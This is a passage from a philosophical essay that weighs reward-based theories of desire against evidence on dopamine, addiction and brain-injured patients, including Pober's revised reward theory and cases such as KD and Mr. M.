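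Pober notes that critics have questioned whether these particular circuits compute reward, but he thinks nobody has challenged the more general idea that brains process and predict the value of rewards. The reward theory could survive if a different brain circuit computed reward. But to repair his argument for the theory, Schroeder would have to find that circuit and show that it was the common cause of action and pleasure.

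### Dopamine that moves a mouse while teaching it

In the standard prediction-error model, dopamine affects behaviour only through learning. It changes what an animal expects, and the animal then acts on those expectations. *Phasic dopamine drives conditioned responding beyond its role in learning* (Hennig, Burrell and colleagues, 2026) argues that dopamine also affects action immediately. The paper reanalyses recordings from several studies in which mice smelled an odour and licked a spout in anticipation of water.

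By the last day of training, one group of 14 mice knew what the odour meant, so learning should no longer have made much difference from one trial to the next. Yet they licked more on trials when the odour produced more dopamine. The average correlation was 0.33, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Bursts of dopamine between trials, with no odour present, also tended to come just before extra licking.

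A correlation like this could arise because an alert mouse has more dopamine and also licks more. Hennig and colleagues therefore give most weight to an earlier experiment in which researchers suppressed dopamine during the odour on a random half of the trials. The mice licked less on those trials. If dopamine affected licking only through learning, suppressing it should have changed licking on the following trials about as much as on the suppressed ones.

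Dopamine seems to strengthen an action the animal already has some reason to perform, rather than simply switching licking on. In another study, researchers stimulated dopamine cells during an odour that never led to water, and the mice hardly licked. The bursts between trials also had no clear effect on licking when a second odour announced the extra rewards.

This supports Schroeder's claim that the signal that drives learning also drives action, at least in thirsty mice. It gives less support to his claim that the dopamine system's function is learning, since the same burst of dopamine both makes a mouse lick immediately and changes its later behaviour. Berridge and Robinson would emphasise the immediate effect. They agree with Schroeder that dopamine is central to motivation but disagree about its function.

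### If there are several dopamine signals

Dopamine may also carry more than one kind of teaching signal. *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal* reports an experiment in which mice had to tell sounds apart. In the tail of the striatum, dopamine reflected the difference between the movement a mouse made and the movement it was expected to make. Repetition alone was enough for this signal to strengthen the link between a sound and a movement. By itself, the signal couldn't teach a mouse to pursue rewards, but it could help turn a rewarded response into a stable habit.

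Something similar happens with events that have nothing to do with reward. *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains* describes an experiment in which rats learned that one neutral cue followed another. The dopamine response to the second cue shrank as the rats came to expect it. When the experimenters swapped the cues so that each followed the wrong partner, the response returned.

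These findings make it important for Schroeder to say exactly which learning signal defines desire. If any signal that strengthens dispositions counts, a mouse wants to make whatever movements it keeps repeating, and Radioman might want the radios on after all. If only signals about reward count, Schroeder has to distinguish them from other kinds of dopamine signal, some of which occur in the same part of the brain. He can try to identify them by their mathematical role, but supporters of the prediction-error and causal-learning accounts disagree about what that role is.

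If one set of dopamine cells produced action, a different set drove reward learning, and opioid circuits produced pleasure, Schroeder would have no common cause to identify with desire. He could still call the learning system "desire", but he could no longer say that people had been talking about it all along, since it wouldn't explain why they pursue things or enjoy them. Natural kindists might say instead that "desire" covers several kinds, as "jade" does. If the same cells drove action and learning, and only pleasure had a separate cause, Schroeder would have a stronger case, but his theory wouldn't explain pleasure, which is one of the main things he wanted it to explain.

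The experiments so far don't show that the system is divided this cleanly. Dopamine cells in different places could still form one system if they shared inputs and did similar calculations. A system can also have several effects, just as a car's engine both turns the wheels and warms the cabin. Schroeder could reasonably wait for more evidence before giving up on a common cause.

But finding one would not be enough to establish his theory. If a single signal caused animals to act, feel pleasure and learn, Schroeder and Sinhababu could agree about exactly how it worked and still disagree about which of these effects are essential to desire.

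## Whether desire is the reward received or the reward expected

Philosophers who agree that desires are states of the reward system can still disagree about which states they are. The system compares reward received with reward expected. Arpaly and Schroeder tie desire to the reward received, so that Nora wants tea because having tea counts as a reward for her. Pober keeps their method and their brain system but ties desire to the reward expected. On his Revised Reward Theory, which the journal *Erkenntnis* accepted in November 2024, Nora wants tea because her reward system expects tea to be rewarding.

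Pober identifies a standing desire with a lasting readiness to respond to signs of the thing wanted. On this view, a monkey that has learned that a light comes before juice wants juice because its reward system responds to the light. Arpaly and Schroeder would say it wants juice because its reward system responds to the juice itself.

### Marge and Homer

Marge has never eaten frog legs, and the thought of them disgusts her. At a dinner party she tries some to avoid upsetting her host. She loves them, and from then on she orders them whenever she can. Homer loved Milky Way bars as a child. Decades later he buys one on a whim, and his mouth waters as he unwraps it, but he finds it much too sweet.

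The original theory seems to imply that Marge wanted frog legs all along and that Homer had not wanted a Milky Way since childhood. Pober thinks it is more natural to say that Marge did not want frog legs until she tasted them, and that Homer badly wanted the bar he bought.

He admits that Arpaly and Schroeder can reply that people are sometimes wrong about what they want. Perhaps Marge had always wanted things that taste like chicken and didn't know that frog legs do. Homer may have wanted a certain taste and wrongly believed that the bar would provide it. This reply is quite plausible for Homer, since disappointed people often say that something wasn't what they wanted after all, but less so for Marge, who had shown no sign of wanting anything on the plate.

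Pober may need the same defence himself. His theory requires an existing link in the brain between the thing someone wants and a cue for it. A woman who longs to see the Pyramids for the first time has never had a cue that led to seeing them. He could say she really wants to see ancient wonders and has learned to expect reward from those. But that replaces the desire she seems to have with a more general one, which is what he dislikes in the original theory's account of Marge.

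Marge and Homer also have different kinds of expectation. Marge had an opinion about frog legs, while Homer's expectation showed in his watering mouth. Pober counts only the reward system's own expectations, which Arpaly and Schroeder call visceral, as desires. On this view, a man could be certain he would enjoy a concert and still not want to go.

### Wanting comes before getting

Pober's main argument doesn't depend on these intuitions. It concerns timing:

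1. An occurrent desire typically moves someone to try to get a thing, so it must be active before she gets it.
2. Activity on the side of reward received changes only when the thing arrives, while expected reward can rise as soon as a sign of it appears.
3. So occurrent desires are activity on the side of expected reward.
4. A standing desire is the lasting state whose activity is the occurrent desire, so standing desires belong on that side too.

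Brain scans give some support to the second step. In *What a stimulus predicts, not what it depicts, determines striatal reward signals*, when people saw a cue, activity in the nucleus accumbens differed between the food offers they later accepted and those they declined. The nucleus accumbens showed no significant response to the outcome. A region at the front of the brain responded most to whether juice arrived.

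The fourth step is the most doubtful. Arpaly and Schroeder don't appear to have answered Pober in print, but they could deny that an occurrent desire is just a standing desire switched on. A standing desire could work like a teacher's marking scheme. The teacher applies the scheme only after the exam, but it explains what pupils revise beforehand, because they have learned from earlier exams which topics they can expect to earn marks. Similarly, Nora's standing desire made her earlier cups of tea rewarding, her reward system learned from them to expect reward from tea, and that expectation now leads her to put the kettle on.

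A drawback of this answer is that Arpaly and Schroeder would have to say Homer was strongly motivated to get a Milky Way without wanting one for its own sake. His trip to the shop would come from an expectation that his desires no longer supported, just as the pupils would go on studying the old topics if the teacher changed her scheme without telling anyone.

Richard Holton and the neuroscientist Kent Berridge (2013) also separate lasting desires from momentary ones. In *Addiction Between Compulsion and Choice*, they imagine an animal that has had plenty of sugar but needs water. It samples a new food that is sweet and completely dry. It would do best to leave the food alone for now but become disposed to want it when it next runs short of sugar. It can do both if one signal sets the disposition and another turns it into an active desire. They suggest that dopamine sets the disposition.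 Their candidate for the other signal is glutamate, another chemical messenger, though they call the evidence for this "far from overwhelming".

In this model, the signal an animal gets from eating creates a standing desire but is not part of it. The desire is the resulting disposition, and cues later trigger it. This supports Pober's view of where standing desires are located, but Holton and Berridge deny that the disposition is any kind of expectation.

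### Whether a desire can be a prediction

Arpaly and Schroeder considered identifying desires with expected reward but rejected the idea because an expectation is a prediction, and desires aren't true or false the way predictions are.

Philosophers usually explain this contrast by direction of fit. A woman who believes that it will be sunny in Boston tomorrow should give up the belief if she wakes to a grey sky, because beliefs are supposed to fit the world. If she wants it to be sunny, the grey sky is no reason to stop wanting it, and she would change the weather if she could. Lauria and Deonna list the idea that the world should conform to our desires among the dogmas of the subject.

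Pober replies with the philosopher Bence Nanay's distinction between what a mental state represents and how its owner uses it. The woman's belief and her desire both represent a sunny day in Boston, and either representation can be accurate or inaccurate. The belief and the desire differ in what she should do if the representation doesn't match the weather. Pober therefore argues that a desire could contain a prediction, as long as she doesn't treat it as she would a belief.

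This shows that a desire can include something true or false, but it doesn't show that an expectation of reward is used the way a desire is. When Homer's chocolate bar disappoints him, his reward system lowers its expectation to fit the facts, just as people revise their beliefs. Pober could reply that the same expectation led Homer to go to the shop, and that people stop wanting things that keep disappointing them.

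Another difficulty is that the prediction and the desire are about different things. Nora wants to have tea, and her reward system predicts that tea will be rewarding. If she gets a cup and it tastes awful, she has the tea she wanted, but the prediction was false.

Holton and Berridge avoid the whole problem by using the arithmetic of prediction without the predictions. Their animal keeps a running average of how good each food has been:

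new average = old average + (value of latest sample − old average) ÷ number of samples, including the latest

If three strawberries had an average value of 4 and the next one is worth 8, the new average is 4 + (8 − 4) ÷ 4, or 5. That number could be a forecast of how good the next strawberry will be. It could also just set how strongly the animal is drawn to strawberries, in which case it would be neither true nor false.

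One experiment suggests that wanting can differ from what an animal has learned to expect. Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, trained rats with a metal lever that came out of the wall just before a squirt of water three times as salty as the sea entered their mouths. The rats learned to turn away from the lever. The experimenters then gave them injections that made their bodies crave salt, and showed them the lever again the next day without any salt water. The rats went to it at once, sniffed it and nibbled it, although they had only ever found that water disgusting. Their interest in a lever paired with sugar didn't increase, and they still ignored a lever paired with nothing.

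This result fits the original theory surprisingly well. When the rats tasted the salt water later that day, they mostly reacted with pleasure, so it would probably have been a reward for them from the moment their bodies needed salt. By Arpaly and Schroeder's definition, they already wanted it when the lever appeared. Pober has more trouble explaining the result, because everything the rats had learned about the water was bad. In his account, the reward system uses information about the state of the body to calculate the reward received, but he doesn't say that it uses this information to calculate the expected reward. He could add that, so that the rats' expectation would combine what they had learned, that the lever means salt, with what their bodies now needed.

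### What an addict wants

In ordinary life, expectations follow rewards fairly closely, so the two versions of the theory usually agree. Addiction may be an exception. *Generalized cue reactivity in rat dopamine neurons after opioids* describes a leading hypothesis that an addictive drug raises dopamine chemically, no matter how well the animal has learned what to expect, so every dose acts like a pleasant surprise.

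For example, suppose a drug is worth 1 to someone who already expects 1 from it. With an ordinary reward, learning would stop there. But if the drug's chemical effect keeps the error at 0.5 and the learning rate is 0.2, each dose raises the expectation by 0.1. After 20 doses he expects 3 from a drug that is still worth 1. In a real brain the expectation would eventually level off.

| Case | Reward expected | Reward received | Original theory | Revised theory |
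|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marge before dinner | None | High | Wants frog legs, or something they provide | Does not want them |
| Homer before his first bite | High | None | Does not want the bar for its own sake | Wants the bar |
| The addict before his next dose | 3 | 1 | Wants the drug with a strength of 1 | Wants the drug with a strength of 3 |

Both theories therefore imply that the addict wants the drug, but they disagree about how much. This matters to Arpaly and Schroeder because they judge people by their intrinsic desires. In one of their examples, a parent leaves infant children in a freezing car overnight to take cocaine. Most people would blame this parent a little less than one who did the same to watch a football match. Arpaly and Schroeder explain the difference by saying that the inflated expectation adds force to the addict's desire without being part of it. Pober holds that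 the inflated expectation is the desire, so on his view this excuse fails, although he thinks there are probably others.

Pober's verdict is closer to what many addicts would say about themselves, but the evidence for it is less direct than the table suggests. His claim that addicts overestimate their reward comes from Berridge and Robinson's work, and he acknowledges that he has put it in terms they reject. They don't think dopamine systems predict reward at all. Berridge (2023) argues that desire can separate completely from learned predictions, and that the brain can even create desires for things a person remembers as bad and expects to be bad again.

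Holton and Berridge support this view with experiments by Cindy Wyvell. She taught rats that a sound meant sugar and, separately, that pressing a lever produced sugar. She then injected amphetamine into the brains of some of the rats to raise their dopamine. In silence, the drugged rats pressed the lever no more than the undrugged ones. When they heard the sound, they pressed it more than four times as often as before, and over 50 per cent more often than undrugged rats that heard it. The extra pressing stopped when the sound did, and it is hard to believe that the rats' opinion of sugar rose and fell with the sound.

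Pober could say that the drug briefly increased the reward system's expectation whenever the sound played. But he would need evidence of that expectation besides the rat's lever pressing. Otherwise "expected reward" would just be a name for whatever makes the rat press the lever.

Addicts may also be a poor test of any theory of desire. In *Reconciling the Manifest and Scientific Images of Addiction* (Blog of the APA, 2025), Quinn Gibson argues that what moves them is not straightforwardly a desire. People weigh ordinary desires when they decide what to do, but an addict's urge leads directly to action unless something stops it, as an intention does. Unlike an intention, it comes unbidden and doesn't respond to the addict's judgement, so Gibson calls it a "hybrid intention". If he is right, Arpaly and Schroeder could accept that the urge is stronger than the desire without having to blame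 habit.

Such urges are not irresistible. Holton and Berridge point out that airline pilots and anaesthetists who will lose their jobs if they fail a random drug test are remarkably good at giving up drugs. Not all cravings start with a cue, either. The philosopher Hanna Pickard distinguishes cue-induced cravings from those that come from a person's goals or from attachment to the drug. Pober's theory fits the cue-induced kind best.

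Some evidence also suggests that addiction affects the response to rewards themselves. *Brain reward function in people with moderate-to-severe cannabis use disorder* compared other people with users who had tried to quit or cut down. The two groups' brain responses differed when they received money but not when they anticipated it. The idea that addiction inflates expectation would suggest the opposite, but the reward was money, and the users might still have overestimated how rewarding cannabis would be.

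### How action guides the choice

Pober thinks the stereotype of desire leaves open whether people want what they expect to find rewarding or what they will in fact find rewarding, so he treats this as a question for science. But neuroscience can only show when each kind of brain activity occurs. The timing supports expected reward only because he also assumes that a desire is what moves someone to go and get something.

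A natural kindist can make that assumption and keep the comparison with water, as long as the familiar effect only helps to find the kind. But Pober has already found the kind, the reward system, and still needs the link with action to decide which of its states are desires. He is therefore using the familiar effect for more than finding the right part of the brain. If he had asked which state determines whether getting something is a reward, he would have had a reason to choose the original theory.

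His definition still includes learning, because the cues must be able to set off a learning signal. This is a problem in the case of Helen, the mother whose illness leaves her unable to learn from reward. Her reward system could still expect reward from her children's success, and this could move her to ring her son before his interview. She still wants her children to thrive if expecting reward is enough for desire, but not if the learning signal is also necessary.

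Pober could give the more believable answer by dropping the requirement about learning. But he would then be defining desire by an expectation that moves people to act, and reward learning would only explain how people usually acquire that expectation.

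## Patients who lose motivation, pleasure or learning

Helen loses one effect of desire and keeps all the others. Illness and injury are rarely so selective, but they sometimes weaken one effect more than another. Schroeder's depressed man, for example, takes only slight pleasure in his wife's successes but doesn't seem to care much less about her.

In his review for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Katz replies that this is true only of standing desires. Pleasure theorists were mainly thinking of occurrent desires, and presumably thought standing desires count as desires because of their connection with occurrent ones. They can therefore say that the man still has his lasting concern for his wife, but that his occurrent desire this evening has faded along with his pleasure.

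Whether this is right depends partly on what depressed people do. If the man stays on the sofa while his wife prepares for an interview, Katz's description fits him well. But suppose he spends the whole evening helping her, although he feels almost nothing at the thought of her getting the job. A pleasure theorist then has to say that habit or duty moves him, or that depression is blocking the pleasure he would otherwise feel.

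### Measuring effort and feeling separately

Many measures of depression don't distinguish between these two men. *Neuroanatomy of post-stroke depression*, for example, relates patients' symptoms to the location of their brain injuries. Its measure of motivation combines difficulty getting started with reduced interest and changes in emotion, so a patient could score badly because he had stopped acting or because he had stopped caring.

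*Disconnecting force from money* describes an experiment that did measure effort and feeling separately, though in people with brain disorders other than depression. Thirteen patients had damage on both sides of the brain to the striatum and the pallidum, a neighbouring structure that carries signals out of it. They had almost stopped doing things on their own initiative but would act when prompted. The experimenters compared them with 13 people with Parkinson's disease who were not taking medication for it.

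Everyone squeezed a hand grip in two tasks. In one, the experimenters told them how hard to squeeze. In the other, how much money they could win depended on how hard they squeezed. The experimenters also measured how well each person's skin conducted electricity, which rises with sweating and so gives some indication of emotion. The two groups responded similarly to instructions, and their skin responded similarly to money. But only the people with Parkinson's disease adjusted their grip to the amount they could win.

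A pleasure theorist might say that the brain-injured patients wanted the money but did nothing about it. But people also sweat when startled or afraid, so the skin response shows only that the money affected them, not that they liked the thought of winning it. An action theorist might say that they didn't want the money, since they could squeeze harder but had no inclination to, or that the injury was blocking a disposition they still had.

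### Parkinson's disease

The other group in this experiment, patients with Parkinson's disease, is more relevant to Schroeder. The disease destroys dopamine cells in the midbrain, which makes movement slow and difficult and can impair learning from reward. Even without medication, these patients still squeezed harder for larger sums. If desires are states that drive learning from reward, one might expect people with the disease to want things less.

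Some people with Parkinson's disease become apathetic. In *Reward sensitivity deficits modulated by dopamine are associated with apathy*, Muhammed, Manohar and colleagues (2016) tested 40 patients by measuring how their pupils and eye movements responded to money. Apathy was associated with a weaker response, and dopamine affected how strong it was.

*Reward sensitivity and action in Parkinson's disease patients with and without apathy* later tested whether it mattered that people had to act to get the money. The experiment included 23 young and 18 elderly healthy people, and then 22 patients both on and off their medication. People had to move their eyes to get a reward on half the trials and got it for doing nothing on the other half. Apathy was associated with a weaker pupil response only when the patients had to act. This suggests that apathetic patients may be as interested as anyone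 else in money they get for doing nothing.

Le Heron, Morris and Manohar (2025), in *Understanding disrupted motivation in Parkinson's disease through a value-based decision-making lens*, explain lost motivation by how people weigh rewards against what it takes to get them. Suppose a walk with a friend is worth 6 to a man and the effort of getting ready counts 4 against it. He will go. If illness raises the 4 to 8, he will stay at home, even though the walk is still worth 6 to him. On this explanation he wants to go as much as before, and an action theorist can agree, because a desire that is outweighed is still a disposition to act.

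These experiments measured how people respond to reward, not how well they learn from it. But even clear evidence of impaired learning wouldn't show that the reward theory predicts that patients lose their desires, because the impairment in Parkinson's disease is partial. Suppose seeing his grandchildren used to contribute 10 to a man's learning signal and watching football contributed 4, and the disease halves both numbers. By Arpaly and Schroeder's measure, he still wants both and still prefers seeing his grandchildren, but he wants to see them only half as much as before.

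Schroeder could avoid this conclusion by saying that the disease damages the route by which desires affect learning but not the desires themselves. Many patients take levodopa, which the brain converts into dopamine. Otherwise, if each tablet strengthened the learning signal, the man's love of his grandchildren would grow after every dose and shrink before the next. Schroeder denies that he cares less about Cecilia when he is sleepy, so he can hardly accept the same result about tablets. But if he measures a desire by what it would contribute to learning in a healthy brain, his opponents can measure it by what it would contribute to action or pleasure in one.

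### A man who couldn't be bothered

*Dopamine reverses reward insensitivity in apathy following globus pallidus lesions* (Adam, Leff and colleagues, 2013) describes a patient, KD, who showed no sign of learning from reward on a task where healthy people did. KD was 41 when strokes damaged the pallidum on both sides of his brain. He recovered physically within days, but he went from being outgoing to quiet and withdrawn. He lost his job and didn't get round to claiming unemployment benefit. He had been keen on music, but when he moved flat he left his music system unassembled because he "couldn't be bothered". He wasn't depressed, and his condition didn't seem to worry him much.

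In the main task, KD watched a light turn from red to amber to green and then had to look quickly at a target. The sooner he looked after the green light, the more money he won:

reward in pence = 150 × e^(−t/100)

Here *t* is the number of milliseconds since the light turned green. Looking 63 milliseconds after the change earned about 80p, and looking 248 milliseconds after it earned about 13p. Looking before the change cost 10p. Since people need about 200 milliseconds to start an eye movement, they could win large rewards only by guessing when the light would change.

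Healthy volunteers learned to take this risk. In the first 100 trials, 30.5 per cent of their eye movements were early, meaning too soon to be reactions to the green light. That rose to 44.6 per cent in the third 100. KD's proportion was 8 per cent at the start and 7 per cent at the end. An hour after a single dose of levodopa, KD's proportion rose from 14 to 43 per cent in one session. The same dose had no significant effect on healthy volunteers.

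| Who was tested | Early eye movements | Average winnings per trial |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy volunteers | 42% | 18p |
| KD before treatment | 8% | 14p |
| KD after 24 weeks on levodopa | 33% | 23p |
| KD after a break from medication | About as before treatment | 14p |
| KD on ropinirole, which acts like dopamine | 45% | 27p |

KD's life improved too, especially on ropinirole. He talked more freely, took more interest in what was happening around him and found a job.

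Learning and motivation disappeared together and came back together, which seems to support Schroeder. But Adam and colleagues doubt that dopamine helped KD only by helping him learn, because he lost most of the improvement when he stopped taking levodopa, and one would expect him to have kept what he had learned. They suggest that dopamine also helped him act despite the effort involved. A second task supports this. Healthy people looked 13 milliseconds faster towards a rewarded side of the screen than towards an unrewarded one. For KD, the difference was 1 millisecond before treatment and 27 after his first dose, and it became insignificant again when he came off the drug.

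KD is also a poor test of the reward theory because he had lost motivation as well as learning. An action theorist can explain just as easily why he seemed to have stopped wanting things. A better test would be someone who learned badly from reward but was still eager to get it.

Some people with damage to the front of the brain come closer to this. According to *Emotion, motivation, decision-making, the orbitofrontal cortex, anterior cingulate cortex, and the amygdala*, damage to two frontal regions leaves patients unable to adjust quickly when experimenters switch which choice brings a reward. These patients are often impulsive and disinhibited, and impulsive people don't seem to lack desires. This counts against any simple claim that people want less as they get worse at learning from reward. It doesn't refute Schroeder, though, because the patients are slow to *change* what they have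 learned and may still learn a good deal.

### People who stop acting

Scientific American's *Drowning Mr. M* describes a more extreme loss of initiative than KD's. Mr. M dived into his pool, swam a few strokes, stopped and sank. He realised he was drowning and knew a few kicks would save him, but he didn't kick until he saw his daughter diving in to rescue him. He later told his family he "just didn't want to swim anymore". Doctors found two large tumours in his brain, one pressing on the basal ganglia, the group of structures that includes the striatum and pallidum.

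The neurologist Dominique Laplane first described this condition in 1981. Patients may lie in bed for days without feeling bored, yet they can do complicated things while someone keeps encouraging them. They still feel hunger and pain. The parents of one 18-year-old woman left her in the shade on a beach. She stayed there as the sun moved round, and got second-degree burns even though she felt the heat. Some patients repeatedly switch a light or a television on and off for no apparent purpose, rather as Radioman does with radios.

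The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions that injuries might turn real people into something like Strawson's Weather Watchers, who have feelings about the world but no disposition to act. Patients like Mr. M are not good examples, because they can act when prompted and most of their emotions fade too. A retired teacher with the same condition said that her nephew's death, which would once have devastated her, was now "really not such a big deal".

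*Neurobehavioral Initiation and Motivation Problems After Acquired Brain Injury* describes a different group of patients, who often know what they want to do and talk about their plans but can't get themselves started. These people still seem to have desires. Action theorists can agree if the patients act once someone prompts them, because the prompt may remove an obstacle rather than give them a new desire.

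A few people have recovered from even more severe conditions and described them. In *On the pathophysiology and treatment of akinetic mutism*, Arnts, van Erp and colleagues review a disorder in which patients are awake and able to move and speak but hardly ever do so. Some briefly talk and move normally when a telephone rings, then fall silent again. One woman who recovered said she hadn't spoken during her illness because "nothing ever came to mind". *Time* reports what may be the same case, that of L, a patient of the neurologist Antonio Damasio. She lay silent and still for six months after a fairly small stroke, and told him afterwards that she had felt no desire to speak or move.

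L's account suggests that she was not full of wishes she couldn't carry out, but it is evidence only about her occurrent desires. Someone who has just woken from dreamless sleep might also say that she had felt no desire for anything all night, without meaning that she had stopped loving her children.

The patient in *Episodically Remitting Akinetic Mutism Following Subarachnoid Hemorrhage* gives some reason to think that standing desires can survive akinetic mutism. After a stroke left him mute and motionless, he suddenly became himself again and asked what had changed in his life, especially about the sale of his beloved fishing boat. By the next morning he was mute again. About a year later he had a seizure, and his personality returned within three days. His emotions came back after four more seizures over the following year.

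He didn't have to learn to love the boat again, so his brain had presumably preserved whatever that love depended on. Schroeder can say that it had preserved the connection between representing the boat and the reward system. But an action theorist or a pleasure theorist can say that the stroke had blocked a disposition to act or feel, and that something temporarily unblocked it.

### Stronger feelings after cingulate damage

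If pleasure and displeasure occur in the anterior cingulate cortex, as Schroeder thinks, damage there should reduce both. He cites older studies in which small injuries made pain less distressing. Katz's main evidence against him is *Changes in emotion after circumscribed surgical lesions* (Hornak, Bramham and colleagues, 2003), which reports on 35 people who had surgery on the front of the brain.

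The researchers asked patients whether they had felt more or less sadness, anger, fear, happiness or disgust since the operation. They scored each change as 0.5, 1 or 1.5 by size, regardless of direction, and added up the scores. Of the 23 patients who answered and had damage on only one side, ten had lost tissue from the anterior cingulate or a neighbouring area. Their average score was 3.75, compared with 1 for the other 13.

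Patients with this damage reported increases in the strength or frequency of their emotions about twice as often as decreases. Five said both sadness and happiness had increased. One man took much more pleasure in nature and music than before and appreciated his friends more. A woman described greater excitement that could "swing quickly into sadness".

These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that the region simply produces pleasure, though Schroeder could reply that the undamaged side of the brain was still producing it. The evidence comes from patients' memories of how they used to feel, and all ten patients also had damage outside the cingulate.

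Surgeons have deliberately damaged the cingulate on both sides to treat mental illness. Arnts and colleagues note that these patients did not develop akinetic mutism, even though cingulate damage, which L had, is a leading suspected cause of that disorder. But *The cingulum bundle* cautions that early studies of these operations often lacked a proper comparison group or formal tests afterwards, and that the surgery damaged many connections to other areas.

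### What a better case would have to show

Brain scans can't always identify a single damaged function either. Laplane, Levasseur and colleagues described eight patients who had lost their drive after injuries that seemed mostly confined to the basal ganglia. But in the seven whose brain activity they measured, the front of the brain was also less active than the rest. If such a patient stops acting and learning, we can't easily tell whether one loss caused the other or the injury caused both.

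A patient with a perfectly isolated injury would help show which effects depend on which parts of the brain, but researchers would still have to decide what he wanted. Suppose KD had never set up his music system again but had smiled whenever a flatmate put on a record. A pleasure theorist would probably say that he still wanted to hear music, and an action theorist would look for something he was prepared to do to hear it. Schroeder would want to know whether the music still contributed to KD's learning signal, which he couldn't determine from the smile or the unused music system.
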